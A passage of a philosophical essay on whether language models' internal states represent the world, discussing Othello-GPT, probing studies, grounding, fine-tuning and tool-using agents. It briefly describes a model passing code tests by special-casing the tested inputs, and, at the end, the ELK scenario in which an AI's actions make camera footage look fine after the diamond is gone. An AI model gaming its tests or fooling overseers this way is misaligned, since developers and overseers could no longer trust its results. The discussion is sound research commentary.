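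The other condition, *success relevance*, is that the system does better at its task because its inner structure matches this particular outer structure. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might, by chance, mirror the distances among asteroids in a distant galaxy, and the brain might even respond to those inner distances. But the match with the asteroids wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

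A rat's *place cells* are the standard example of a match that plausibly passes the test. Each of these brain cells is most active when the rat is in a certain place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other strongly. In several models of route-planning, the rat's brain runs through this network "offline" to find the shortest way to a goal. If these models are right, a rat whose place-cell connections matched its surroundings badly would choose worse routes.

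### The Othello board

The best-known example in AI is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Two people play Othello on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, which flips them to the player's colour. The model's vocabulary had sixty "words", one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Its training data contained no explicit description of the board, such as the fact that C4 is next to B4.

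The researchers trained the model separately on about 140,000 championship games and on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves. After training on the synthetic games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, against 5.17% after training on the championship games and 93.29% with no training. Memory alone can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every training game that began with it, and trained again.

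They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the model's activity. At the best layer, a probe with one hidden layer got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so the probe wasn't simply computing the board from traces of the moves. But linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activity, never got below 20% error.

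Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had done poorly because they were trained to classify discs by colour. Othello-GPT represents a disc as belonging either to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, so its representation of a black disc changes with every turn. A linear probe trained on the categories "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified about 99.6% of squares correctly.

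Both teams also tested whether altering the model's internal activity changed its predictions. Li and colleagues altered the activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 when they left the activity alone. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The model can't have learned what to do on those boards by memorising games. Nanda and colleagues got equally good results just by adding a fixed direction to the activity at each layer, with 0.10 errors for a flipped disc and 0.02 for an erased one.

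This is strong evidence of causal sensitivity. Success relevance is also fairly clear, since the legal moves depend on where the discs are, and the model makes wrong moves when its internal board is wrong.

However, Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough near the end, when most empty squares are legal moves. Changing the inner board still changed the predictions in those positions, so the model seems to have more than one way of predicting moves.

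Later work supports the main finding. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in unsupervised grounding, which matches the models' features to the board without labelled examples. This helps answer the worry that labels teach an ordinary probe a structure the model lacks. The seven models also learned very similar board features.

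### Places, dates and capitals

Othello has 64 squares and a short list of rules. The structure that a model of ordinary text should contain is much harder to specify, because text is about nearly everything. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) took the idea of a world model literally and tried to extract a map of the world from language models.

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" studied existing models, mainly Meta's Llama-2 family. It ran the names of almost 40,000 places through each model and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from the model's internal activity. It scored the predictions by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average every time. On places the probe had not seen, the largest model scored 0.91 for the world and 0.86 for the United States, but only 0.36 for New York City, where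 many of the places were obscure. Probes also predicted dates, scoring 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died and 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books.

A probe could get such a score even if the model had only one state for "in France", another for "in Japan" and so on, with no geometry connecting them. Because the probe learns from real coordinates, it might supply the geometry itself by placing every French town in the middle of France.

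To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark withheld one country at a time from the probe's training. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Chance would give 0.5. Withholding the country raised the largest model's error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put a withheld country in the right direction but not the right spot. They take this as weak evidence that the models contain spatial relations and that the probe had memorised how to convert them into human coordinates. They point out that a hierarchy of regions that ignores national borders could produce the same result.

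These scores show that the information is present but don't show that the model uses it. Gurnee and Tegmark did find a single neuron in a smaller model that tracked release dates, and fixing it at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a famous work came out. But they only conjectured that a fuller world model underlies such predictions.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, went further by intervening on GPT-Neo, a small language model. They gave it prompts that named a city and ended with "is located in the country of", and altered its activity partway through. Pushing the activity away from the city's true coordinates, as measured by a probe, cut the model's accuracy to nearly zero. Pushing it closer to them raised accuracy by only 0.0018, perhaps because the model was already doing as well as it could.

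The collapse is less impressive than it sounds, because one can push activity away from a location indefinitely, and eighty steps may have left the model in a state that no text would ever produce. That kind of damage could cause a collapse without having anything to do with geography. In a different experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer, and then moved the activity for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil went up, and those for Japan, China and South Korea went down, although not by enough to change the answer. This effect was smaller than the collapse, but it is more convincing because general damage wouldn't be expected to favour South American countries.

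Neither experiment quite tests Williams's condition. A structural correspondence is between *relations*, so the processing has to respond to how one state relates to another. The closest evidence is in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023).

Researchers asked GPT-2 Medium for the capital of Poland and tracked its most likely answer from layer to layer. The answer was "Poland" at first, then became "Warsaw" when one layer added a certain vector (a list of numbers) to the model's activity. The researchers saved that vector and inserted it while the model was processing a nonsense string that repeated "China" among the words "table", "mug" and "free". The string didn't mention capitals, but "Beijing" became the most likely next word. So the same vector led from Poland to Warsaw and from China to Beijing, just as you can move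 ten kilometres north from any town on a map.

The method didn't always work. On average the right capital rose from about tenth place to third, and it came first in 21.3% of cases. In about 37%, the vector had no real effect. Merullo and colleagues suspect the model had only weak associations for countries that people seldom write about. In one failure, the model gave Vienna as the capital of Armenia. The method also worked only for one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, and it played no role when the answer was already in the prompt. Williams therefore treats it as an example of the kind of evidence that would show causal sensitivity, and thinks each proposed correspondence needs its own test.

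*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) looks for this arithmetic in selected parts of a model's activity, using pairs such as Athens and Greece, Tulsa and its state, and Algeria and the dinar. But a fixed step from country to capital is only one relation, and a model could have many such relations without having a coherent map.

### Good predictions from a bad map

A model can predict well without a coherent map. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A model that always gives each column the same probability contains no information about the board. But if the columns are 1,000 discs high, its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

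Their alternative looks at longer continuations. If two routes through a city end at the same corner, the model should allow the same onward journeys after both. If they end at different corners, the model should allow some journey after one route but not the other, and that difference should match the city's actual streets.

Researchers trained models on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, built from the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of the turns they proposed were possible, they usually found the shortest route, and a probe seemed able to read the current location from their activity. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by each model's routes, it looked little like Manhattan, with streets running in physically impossible directions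 and flyovers over other streets. The models' navigation also broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

So a probe can find a taxi's location in a model that has the streets wrong. A model can do well on familiar trips without knowing much about where each street leads. On the same tests, the Othello-GPT trained on the 20 million random games did better than the one trained on championship games, which failed. Random games include positions that experts avoid, which may be why the model learned more about the board from them.

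A year later, the same first author led a different kind of test. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. Johannes Kepler could also predict planets' positions, by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Isaac Newton went further and found the law of gravity that explains the ellipses.

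To test whether the transformer had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. Many rules can fit a few examples, so a network's predictions for other cases reveal its *inductive bias*, the kind of rule it tends to learn when the data don't determine one. A network that already relied on Newtonian mechanics should have predicted Newtonian forces. This one predicted forces poorly, and the formula that best described its predictions was nonsense. The best-fitting formula also differed from one set of solar systems to another.

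They tested Othello models similarly, by giving each board position an arbitrary label and seeing how the models extended the labels to new games. The models tended to group boards by which moves were legal next rather than by where the discs were.

I don't think that these results cancel the earlier ones.

 

Changing the inner board still changes Othello-GPT's moves, so the board does affect how the model performs the task it learned. Vafa and colleagues add that the model doesn't readily carry the board over to new tasks. Similarly, a transformer trained on orbits could represent where the planets are without having any state for the forces between them, just as Kepler's ellipses described the planets' paths without a law of gravity. The shifting laws are more worrying, because they suggest a patchwork of rules instead of one structure that the model uses throughout.

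*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer failed. It notes that the failure persisted with up to 20 billion training tokens (pieces of data), so more data may not fix it, and argues that inductive biases guide which world model a transformer learns. Other researchers doubt that the inner models are generally clean. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, cite work that describes them as collections of learned rules of thumb. The evidence still supports the finding that sequence models contain and use some of the structure behind their data, but accurate prediction alone does not show that a sequence model has a complete and coherent world model.

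### The world or the statistics of text

Even if a language model contains a good map and uses it, the map might represent something other than the world. Lyre (2024) writes in *Understanding AI* that large amounts of text "somehow mirror the world". For example, people mention Paris and Versailles in the same sentence more often than Paris and Perth. A model that tracked only which words occur together would therefore end up with a structure that also fits the geography, and that fit might be a side effect.

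Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier studies that roughly recovered the relative positions of cities from counts of which words occur together, although the correlations were fairly weak. In 2012, Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth. Because Middle-earth is fictional, that structure can match only the book and its maps, not distances between real places.

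Williams proposes an experiment to separate the two readings, using cases where the world and the statistics of words disagree. For example, Canberra is the capital of Australia, but people probably mention Sydney and Australia together more often. The same may be true of Lagos and Nigeria, whose capital is Abuja. A researcher would shift the geometry of one layer slightly towards the real relations between countries and capitals, then measure how well the model does. Starting again from the original model, the researcher would shift the geometry towards the word statistics instead. If the model relies on a match with the world, then in some layer the first change should help more than the second, and weakening the match with the world should do more harm than weakening the match with the statistics.

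Chen and colleagues strengthened and weakened the match with real coordinates but not the match with word statistics, so their results can't show which of the two the model was using. They also scored the model on whether it named the right country. Williams objects that a model trained only to predict text succeeds when it gives the most likely next word, whether or not that word is true.

Even if shifting the geometry towards the real capitals helped more, a sceptic could say that the model matches the statistics of encyclopedias and atlases, which rarely get capitals wrong, rather than those of text in general. Testing cases that encyclopedias also get wrong could answer this objection, but a text-trained model would have little chance of getting those right. The experiment can rule out particular rival explanations, such as simple counts of words that occur together, but not every structure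 in text that happens to agree with the world.

### Which board, which city

Even when a model is not trained on text, structure alone does not determine what its internal states represent. Rotating an Othello board by 180 degrees leaves the starting position unchanged and turns every legal game into another legal game, with each move at A4 now at H5. The relations among Othello-GPT's states therefore fit the board equally well in either orientation. A state represents A4 rather than H5 because the input "A4" causally affects it.

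The same holds for whole boards. If two pairs of players in different countries played the same moves, the inner board would match both their boards equally. It would also match a synthetic game with the same moves, which a computer generated and nobody ever played on a board. The category "mine" applies to whoever has the next move in any game with that transcript, and "yours" to the opponent, so neither refers to a particular player.

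Language models show something similar. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 small grids of zeros with a single 1 and asked in which direction the 1 lay. After a few examples of north and east, the model could also answer for south and west, even when the researchers rotated the grids so that "north" no longer pointed up. The relations among the directions stayed the same, and the examples determined which way north was. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe likewise needed real coordinates before it could place a country correctly.

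The gap matters more with a city. There are at least two Londons, one in England and one in Ontario, and Chen and colleagues had to add the district name to each city so that their model would not confuse them. The extra description works because the two Londons are different. If a distant planet had an exact duplicate of Manhattan, with the same 4,580 intersections, a perfect inner map would fit both, and no description of the streets would favour ours.

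The map recovered from the models trained on taxi rides fits Manhattan badly, but it exactly fits an imaginary city with impossible streets and flyovers. If a set of states represented whatever shared its structure, the models would have a perfect map of that city and would have made no mistake. To call it a bad map of Manhattan, we have to appeal to something besides its structure, such as where the taxi rides took place or what the training rewarded.

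## A language model before and after fine-tuning

A language model's internal map of cities can fit both the real cities and the way people write about them. Training history may help to decide which one the map is about, but a chatbot is trained in two stages. Pre-training rewards predicting text, while fine-tuning rewards giving answers that people rate highly, often for being accurate. So the model's states might be about text after pre-training and about the world after fine-tuning.

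In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that text alone could not teach a system what words mean. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and talking by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus finds the cable and listens in. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns and gradually learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it breaks the cable and starts answering A in B's place, with replies much like the ones B would have sent. But when A mentions coconuts, the octopus cannot connect the signal to actual coconuts, because it has only ever encountered the signals.

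Bender and Koller used the octopus to write about understanding. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams points out that it raises a similar difficulty for representation. If a model's inputs, outputs and training data are all text, it is hard to see what could make one of its states about coconuts rather than the word "coconut".

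In 1990, Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more symbols, never to the things they stand for. Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem*. Language models compute with vectors instead of symbols, so Coelho Mollo and Millière called the modern version *The Vector Grounding Problem* in their 2023 paper of that title. They think some language models can solve it.

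### Two conditions

"Grounding" has several meanings. Coelho Mollo and Millière concentrate on *referential grounding*, the link between a representation and the thing in the world it is about, because other kinds of grounding can leave that link unexplained. For example, engineers might say they have grounded the word "dog" by linking it to pictures of dogs inside the same system, but this connects one representation to another and doesn't explain what connects the pictures to dogs.

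The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for an internal state to represent something in the world. The state must stand in an appropriate causal or informational relation to that thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Both conditions come from teleosemantic theories. The first resembles the condition in causal theories, but without the second, a state could carry information and never be wrong.

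Language models plausibly meet the first condition through human writers. Someone sees a coconut and writes about it, the text ends up in a training set, and training adjusts the model's weights. People rely on indirect links like this too. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can still think about it. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, accepts this part of the argument because such links are common in ordinary human talk.

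The octopus also meets the condition, or at least comes close. When A sees a coconut and sends a signal, the signal changes something in the octopus. This links the octopus to coconuts causally, so if it still has no state about them, the lack of a causal chain can't be the reason.

Text carries more information about lasting facts than about temporary ones. Williams notes that people constantly use words for things that are absent, past, merely possible or fictional. The word "coconut" appears in recipes and novels written far from any coconut, so it is weak evidence that one is nearby. But thousands of writers say that coconuts grow on palms because coconuts do grow on palms, even if hardly any of them were looking at a palm when they wrote it. A model trained on text is therefore more likely to have states about what the capital of Poland is than about what is on somebody's kitchen table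 this morning.

Some philosophers think a causal history is enough for reference, at least for names. On a view that goes back to Saul Kripke, a speaker can refer to Nixon by using a name that other speakers have passed down from when he was first named, even if the speaker knows nothing substantial about him. Ostertag (2025) asks whether this kind of history grounds reference when a language model produces the name. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns that the appeal to history can make reference look too thin, as if it were only a causal chain from an object through the training data to the output.

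In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) gives the example of a model that finishes training having learned only that a capital letter often follows a full stop. It would have the same causal ancestry as a good model, but nobody would want to say it understood the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière can avoid treating the two models alike because their conditions apply to particular states, and a state that tracks full stops carries no information about coconuts.

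### Warsaw and Kraków

Williams gives an example that separates what the two stages of training select for. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news spreads slowly, so for a while most people still complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". Nobody retrains the language model, and it also answers "Warsaw".

If the model's task is to predict text, that answer is right. Some invented numbers show how strongly pre-training would favour it. Say that 98 out of 100 new texts still have "Warsaw" and two have "Kraków". A model that gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.98 and "Kraków" 0.02 has an average loss of

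−0.98 ln 0.98 − 0.02 ln 0.02 ≈ 0.10.

A model that tracks the actual capital and reverses the two probabilities has an average loss of

−0.98 ln 0.02 − 0.02 ln 0.98 ≈ 3.83.

More pre-training on these texts would push the better-informed model back towards the outdated answer.

In a common fine-tuning method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. If the developers asked people to prefer accurate answers, "Warsaw" won comparisons because Warsaw is the capital of Poland, so the answer's truth helps explain why the model now gives it.

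Williams concludes that a model with this history can have the task of giving true answers. After the move, its answer "Warsaw" is a failure, though the same answer to the same question would be a success for a model that has only had pre-training.

This is also Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument for the second condition. In a 2026 commentary on the Brains Blog, they write that states which help a model give true answers survive fine-tuning because of the information they carry. What counts as success then depends on how the world is.

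However, the whole model's task doesn't settle what its internal states are about. Williams describes a text predictor that has to imitate someone who is bad at geography. It might first work out the real capital and then change the answer to a likely mistake. It would then contain a state about real capitals even though its only task was predicting text. In our example, that state would be wrong after the move, but the output "Warsaw" would still be a success. Conversely, a fine-tuned model could reach true answers by relying on which words usually occur together. We could tell which of these is happening only by finding a correspondence that the network exploits, which requires intervening on the network.

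Coelho Mollo and Millière allow, more tentatively, that pre-training may sometimes be enough. Their best cases are formal ones such as board games, where tracking the board is an efficient way to predict the next move. Ordinary text offers many more shortcuts for prediction. Søgaard argues that language models can't store most of their training text and so have to predict what comes next, which he thinks requires semantics. Limited memory is a good reason to expect some compressed structure in the model, but a summary of how people write about Poland would also save memory, so that structure need not be a model of Poland itself.

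### Truth or human belief

The argument from fine-tuning assumes that human ratings reward truth. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, disputes this. It argues that a pre-trained model's states represent co-occurrence statistics (which words appear together), and that fine-tuning redirects those states towards the beliefs people express in texts and ratings. On this view, fine-tuning still doesn't give the model states about the world.

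Poland's capital gives us a way to compare the three candidates.

| Situation | Most likely next word | What the raters believe | Actual capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | Warsaw | Warsaw | Warsaw |
| After the move, before the news spreads | Warsaw | Warsaw | Kraków |
| Raters have heard the news, but most texts are old | Warsaw | Kraków | Kraków |
| No move, but raters believe a false report of one | Warsaw | Kraków | Warsaw |

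Raters who know about the move would reward "Kraków" even though "Warsaw" is still the more likely next word. So fine-tuning can select for something other than text statistics. But in the two situations where belief and fact differ, raters reward the answer they believe. If the model's states are about human beliefs, "Warsaw" is still correct just after the move and becomes a mistake only as people hear the news.

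A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière might reply that something always comes between a system and the world. The frog's snap depends directly on the image on its retina, yet few people conclude that the frog represents its retina. But the frog gets no meal if there is no fly, whereas the language model gets its full reward for a false answer if the rater believes it. This difference makes the human-belief reading quite persuasive for ratings that people give from memory.

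This argument is less persuasive when something could show the raters to be wrong. If raters have to check a government website before choosing an answer, the actual capital affects the reward even when a rater starts out mistaken. The website is also text, but the government updates it when the capital moves. Developers might also throw out ratings that later turn out to be false. So the same model could have states about Poland's capital, which raters can look up, and states about what people think on questions that nobody checked.

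Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, raises a related objection to the whole approach. Teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals without language, which evolution selected for success at things like feeding and fleeing. A language model's training selects for linguistic adequacy. Cojocariu argues that this selection history gets its connection to the world from human raters, and that the model's causal relation to the world is only inherited, unlike an animal's close coupling with its surroundings.

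A system's connection to the world can come through other people, as the uranium example suggests. A pupil who learns about uranium from a teacher has thoughts about uranium, even though the teacher marks the pupil's answers and may sometimes mark them wrongly. But unlike a language model, the pupil can already see, touch and move things, and has plenty of states that don't depend on teachers. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede in their commentary that language models' complete dependence on human go-betweens is a substantial difference.

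Cojocariu also sets a higher standard for grounding, which he thinks only living organisms that encounter the world and have concerns about it can achieve. No change to the ratings could turn a language model into such an organism. That may matter for whether the model understands anything, but a thermostat doesn't meet the standard either, and it plausibly represents the temperature. Cojocariu also argues that no test conducted in language can distinguish real grounding from sufficiently powerful mastery of language. This seems right about question-and-answer tests, but the two conditions are partly about how the model came to be as it is, which no conversation with it would settle.

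Others doubt that these models represent the world at all. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that truths about the world reach them only through the people who supply texts and ratings, who can easily distort those truths. It also treats a model's invented facts as evidence against representation. But a model that misrepresented the world would also produce distorted or invented claims. An invented court case is a mistake about the law only if the model's states or outputs are about the law, so inventions alone can't count against the representational view.

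Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, treats the language model as a model in the scientific sense and concludes that it represents a class of appropriate text, which its makers have constructed. This fits fine-tuning well, because developers reward politeness and harmlessness along with accuracy. But the account is mainly about what the finished model represents as a whole. A language model could represent a kind of text while some of its internal states are about cities, just as a weather model might represent the atmosphere while one of its variables is about the wind over Kraków.

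It is a separate question whether any of this affects what a system can do. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can be competent about the world without having states directed at the world, at least where the competence is understanding. This is plausible for most everyday questions. People are mostly right about capital cities, so a model that represented only their beliefs about capitals could still plan a trip to Poland. It would be more likely to fail on questions that people get wrong or have no opinion about.

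### Whether fine-tuning can make the difference

Fine-tuning often changes a model little compared with pre-training. Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure could determine whether a model's states are about anything. He argues that fine-tuning isn't why language models are so impressive, so it seems the wrong place to look for the source of their meaning.

Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a complicated system can produce impressive output without having any states that are about its surroundings, which even a simple animal can have. Fine-tuning may do little to improve a model's output and still change what counts as a mistake.

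That answer is right, but it doesn't settle which states acquire the new function. Pre-training built nearly all of the model's states. If fine-tuning mostly taught the model a polite tone, a state that links Poland to Warsaw may have stayed the same only because nothing in the training acted to change it. To say that fine-tuning selected the state for accuracy, we would want evidence that fine-tuning would have changed it if it had led to false answers. Ideally, we would also have evidence that fine-tuning did change similar states that led to false answers.

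Søgaard sharpens the difficulty with a thought experiment. Suppose a pre-trained model, A, is already so good at dialogue that fine-tuning doesn't change it, so the fine-tuned model, B, has exactly the same weights. If only chatbots refer to things in the world, B refers and A doesn't. Suppose someone then uploads both, and people copy them, and copy the copies, until there are thousands of identical files. Whether one of these files refers to anything would then depend on which upload it came from, which Søgaard finds absurd.

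Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that if fine-tuning changed nothing, it selected nothing, so B gained no functions that A lacked. But Søgaard has a harder case, in which two models differ only in the hundredth decimal place of a single weight. A tiny update would then separate a model that refers from one that doesn't. The natural reply is that functions come in degrees and a tiny update adds hardly any, but this makes it harder to give a yes-or-no answer about whether any real model refers.

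In other cases they accept that identical models can differ in grounding. In *Lucky Pre-Training*, two models have the same weights, but the first got them by pre-training and fine-tuning, while the second got them by pre-training alone, through an extraordinary coincidence. On their view, any states that owe their grounding to fine-tuning in the first model are ungrounded in the second. After Poland's move, then, "Warsaw" could be a mistake in one model and not in the other, although no test of the two networks could tell them apart. Most people who accept that a forged banknote can be a perfect copy of a real one won't find this incoherent. But it does mean that someone who has a model's weights and no record of its training can't tell from the weights alone which of its states are grounded.

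Søgaard would rather give internal structure a larger role. He sorts the debate into five positions:

1. Language models have only syntax, meaning patterns in the order of words.
2. They also grasp how expressions relate to one another, for example that buying a car implies buying a vehicle, but they don't refer to anything.
3. They refer by means of world models, whose structure matches that of the things they refer to.
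4. They refer because their training connects them to chains of human speakers.
5. Only chatbots refer, because they have had feedback from people.

Søgaard defends a sixth position, which combines world models with chains of speakers and applies to both pre-trained models and chatbots. Colour words might get their reference mainly from structure, since red is closer to orange than to green. A name like "James" might get its reference mainly from a chain of speakers, because nothing about James fits the name. Søgaard assigns the fifth position to the 2023 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*. The final version fits that position less well, since it leaves some room for grounding from pre-training.

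His main evidence for the role of structure is that researchers can line up a model's word vectors for two languages and extract a bilingual dictionary without starting from any translations. They can also map language models onto image models. He argues that this shouldn't work if a model had learned only how the words of one language relate to one another.

English and German speakers live in similar surroundings and write about similar things, so the statistics of the two languages could match even in models that represented nothing but text. Søgaard also distinguishes between *weak* reference, to some representation of the world, and *strong* reference, to the world itself. He claims empirical support only for the weak kind. Matching a language model to an image model would show at most that "horse" corresponds to a certain kind of picture.

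Testing a model against several theories at once, as Goldstein and Levinstein do, helps little with the Kraków case. Just after the move, the link from Poland to Warsaw fits the old political map and the current statistics of text equally well, so we can't tell from structure alone that the link is wrong. We also need to know what the model was supposed to track.

### Cameras and bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that giving the octopus a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for its internal model to be a model of the actual world. If their argument from fine-tuning works, the camera isn't necessary, because that argument concerns models trained only on text.

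To show that it isn't sufficient, they imagine a device that records everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime. A model trained on many such recordings would learn to predict each moment from the ones before it. It would link the word "coconut" to the look of a coconut and the movements of opening one, and it would have far more information about the world than any text could supply. But it would be trained to continue recordings of other people's lives, which is the same kind of task as predicting text. If predicting text doesn't give a model any function beyond text, then predicting recordings doesn't seem to give it any function beyond recordings.

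Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the same reasoning to CLIP, a real model that learned to match images with their captions. Photographs of dogs come from dogs, so CLIP meets the causal condition. But its training rewarded it for pairing the right caption with the right image, and they see no clear standard of success beyond that matching.

This verdict may be too harsh. The horse detector also learned by matching photographs to words that people had supplied, and teleosemanticists usually hold that it represents horses. The annotators were trying to label each animal correctly, whereas people who write captions may be joking or describing their holiday. The annotators' words are therefore more reliable, but it is hard to see why that should make one system represent horses and the other only pictures of them.

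Giving a language model a robot body doesn't automatically make its internal model a model of the actual world either. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?" into steps like finding a sponge, and other software moves the robot. The language model stays the same whether or not the robot finds the sponge, so its states gain no function from the robot's successes. Coelho Mollo and Millière think newer robot models are more promising because their training connects perception, action and success.

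### Code that runs

Developers can fine-tune a model without relying on people's opinions of its answers. They can ask it to write a program, run the program, and reward the model if the program passes a set of tests. A program that divides by zero crashes even if every rater believes it works. As with the frog's missing meal, success depends on what happens, not on what somebody thinks has happened. States that help the model predict how a program will behave therefore have a better claim to be about programs than states shaped only by ratings.

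The benefit doesn't extend to everything the program is about. Suppose the task is to write a function that gives the number of days in any month. The year 1900 was not a leap year, but the person who wrote the tests thought it was, so the test for February 1900 expects 29 and correct code fails. Running the code ties the model's success to facts about computers, such as whether the function runs and what number it returns, but which number counts as right still depends on what the test writer believed about the calendar.

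A model can also pass the tests without solving the problem. If it can tell which months the tests will cover, it can write a function that returns correct answers for those months and nonsense for all others. The model then gets the full reward, and training strengthens whatever states tracked the tests.

Training on tasks with tools extends this to other parts of the world. A developer might ask a model to book a train ticket and reward it if a reservation appears in the railway's database. States that track which trains have free seats would help the model earn the reward, and the reward would not depend on a rater's opinion about the seats. But if the developer built a copy of the booking site for training, the reward depended on the seats in the copy, and training selected for states that track those seats. We would need a further argument to show that these states are about real trains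 once the model is deployed.

Tools also change how a model is causally connected to the world. A chatbot that can search the web might find the Polish government's announcement and answer "Kraków", although its weights still favour "Warsaw". One of its states then depends on a recent event through a causal chain that is active while the model is running. This partly answers Cojocariu's complaint about inherited ancestry, though the chain still passes through text that somebody wrote.

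### Agents built from parts

Once the chatbot has found the announcement, it is no longer obvious what is doing the representing, a question Coelho Mollo and Millière raise in their commentary. Many AI systems now combine one or more language models with search, an external memory and programs that carry out actions. The content might belong to the language model, a planning component, the temporary state of the whole system, or a loop of tool use over time. They suggest that we may need a modular theory, in which different components acquire content through different histories and roles.

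Suppose Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, and a travel agent of this kind has a language model whose weights still favour "Warsaw". Last week, after a search, the agent recorded the change in a file of notes, which a planning program reads before booking anything. When a customer asks for a trip to Poland's capital, the system correctly books a hotel in Kraków, although the language model on its own would have picked Warsaw.

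If the developers trained the language model together with the notes and the search tool, rewarding it when the trip went well, then its habit of writing and reading notes has a function that involves real places. If they connected a finished language model to the notes and the search tool without further training, the case is closer to SayCan, and the language model's states don't acquire any function from the success of the trips.

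The developers might still have selected the arrangement for its results. Suppose they tried twenty ways of combining the parts and kept the one that sent the fewest customers to the wrong city. The notes file would then be there because it kept the system's information up to date. On a view like Shea's, where a stabilised outcome can give a system its task, the whole arrangement could have the task of getting people to the right place, even though training never gave the language model that task. In that case, looking only at the model's activations would miss the content.

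Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content for AI should explain error, identify which states carry the content, and help predict the effects of interventions. The last two are easy to check in the travel agent. If someone changes "Kraków" to "Gdańsk" in the notes and the next customer gets a hotel in Gdańsk, the planner is relying on the notes. If the hotel is in Warsaw, the planner didn't use the notes, and the answer probably came from the weights.

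Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that the content of such states may also not match human concepts, because the pressures that shaped them were so different from those that shaped ours. At different times, the same model was trained on rewards based on raters, tests and booking records. One of its states might track something like *the answer that will pass whatever check comes next*, which agrees with the truth about Poland as long as the checks do. English has no word for that, and researchers using a probe trained to detect *capital of Poland* could find the state and give it the wrong name.

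## A camera feed and the diamond it shows

As long as every check is reliable, a state that tracks the truth behaves identically to one that tracks whatever answer will pass the next check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, turned this difficulty into a thought experiment that AI alignment researchers still use. In it, an AI system operates the machinery of a vault to protect a diamond.

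The system's core is a *predictor*, a network that receives the camera's footage so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they would approve of. Many of these actions are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage, which can look fine even when the diamond is gone.

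Suppose researchers find a state inside the predictor that was active in training exactly when the diamond sat on its pedestal, and they label it "diamond safe". The camera showed a diamond at the same times, so the state may represent the diamond or only the camera's picture of it.

### Near and far causes

Light reflected from the diamond reaches the camera, which produces a picture, and the picture activates the state. The diamond is the *distal* (far) cause of the state and the picture is a *proximal* (near) cause. The disjunction problem arose because horses and night cows could both set off one detector. Here a single causal chain leads to the state, and any link in it could be what the state represents. Justin Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* raises the same problem about seeing a snake: what makes the resulting mental state about the snake and not about the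 snake-shaped impression on the retina?

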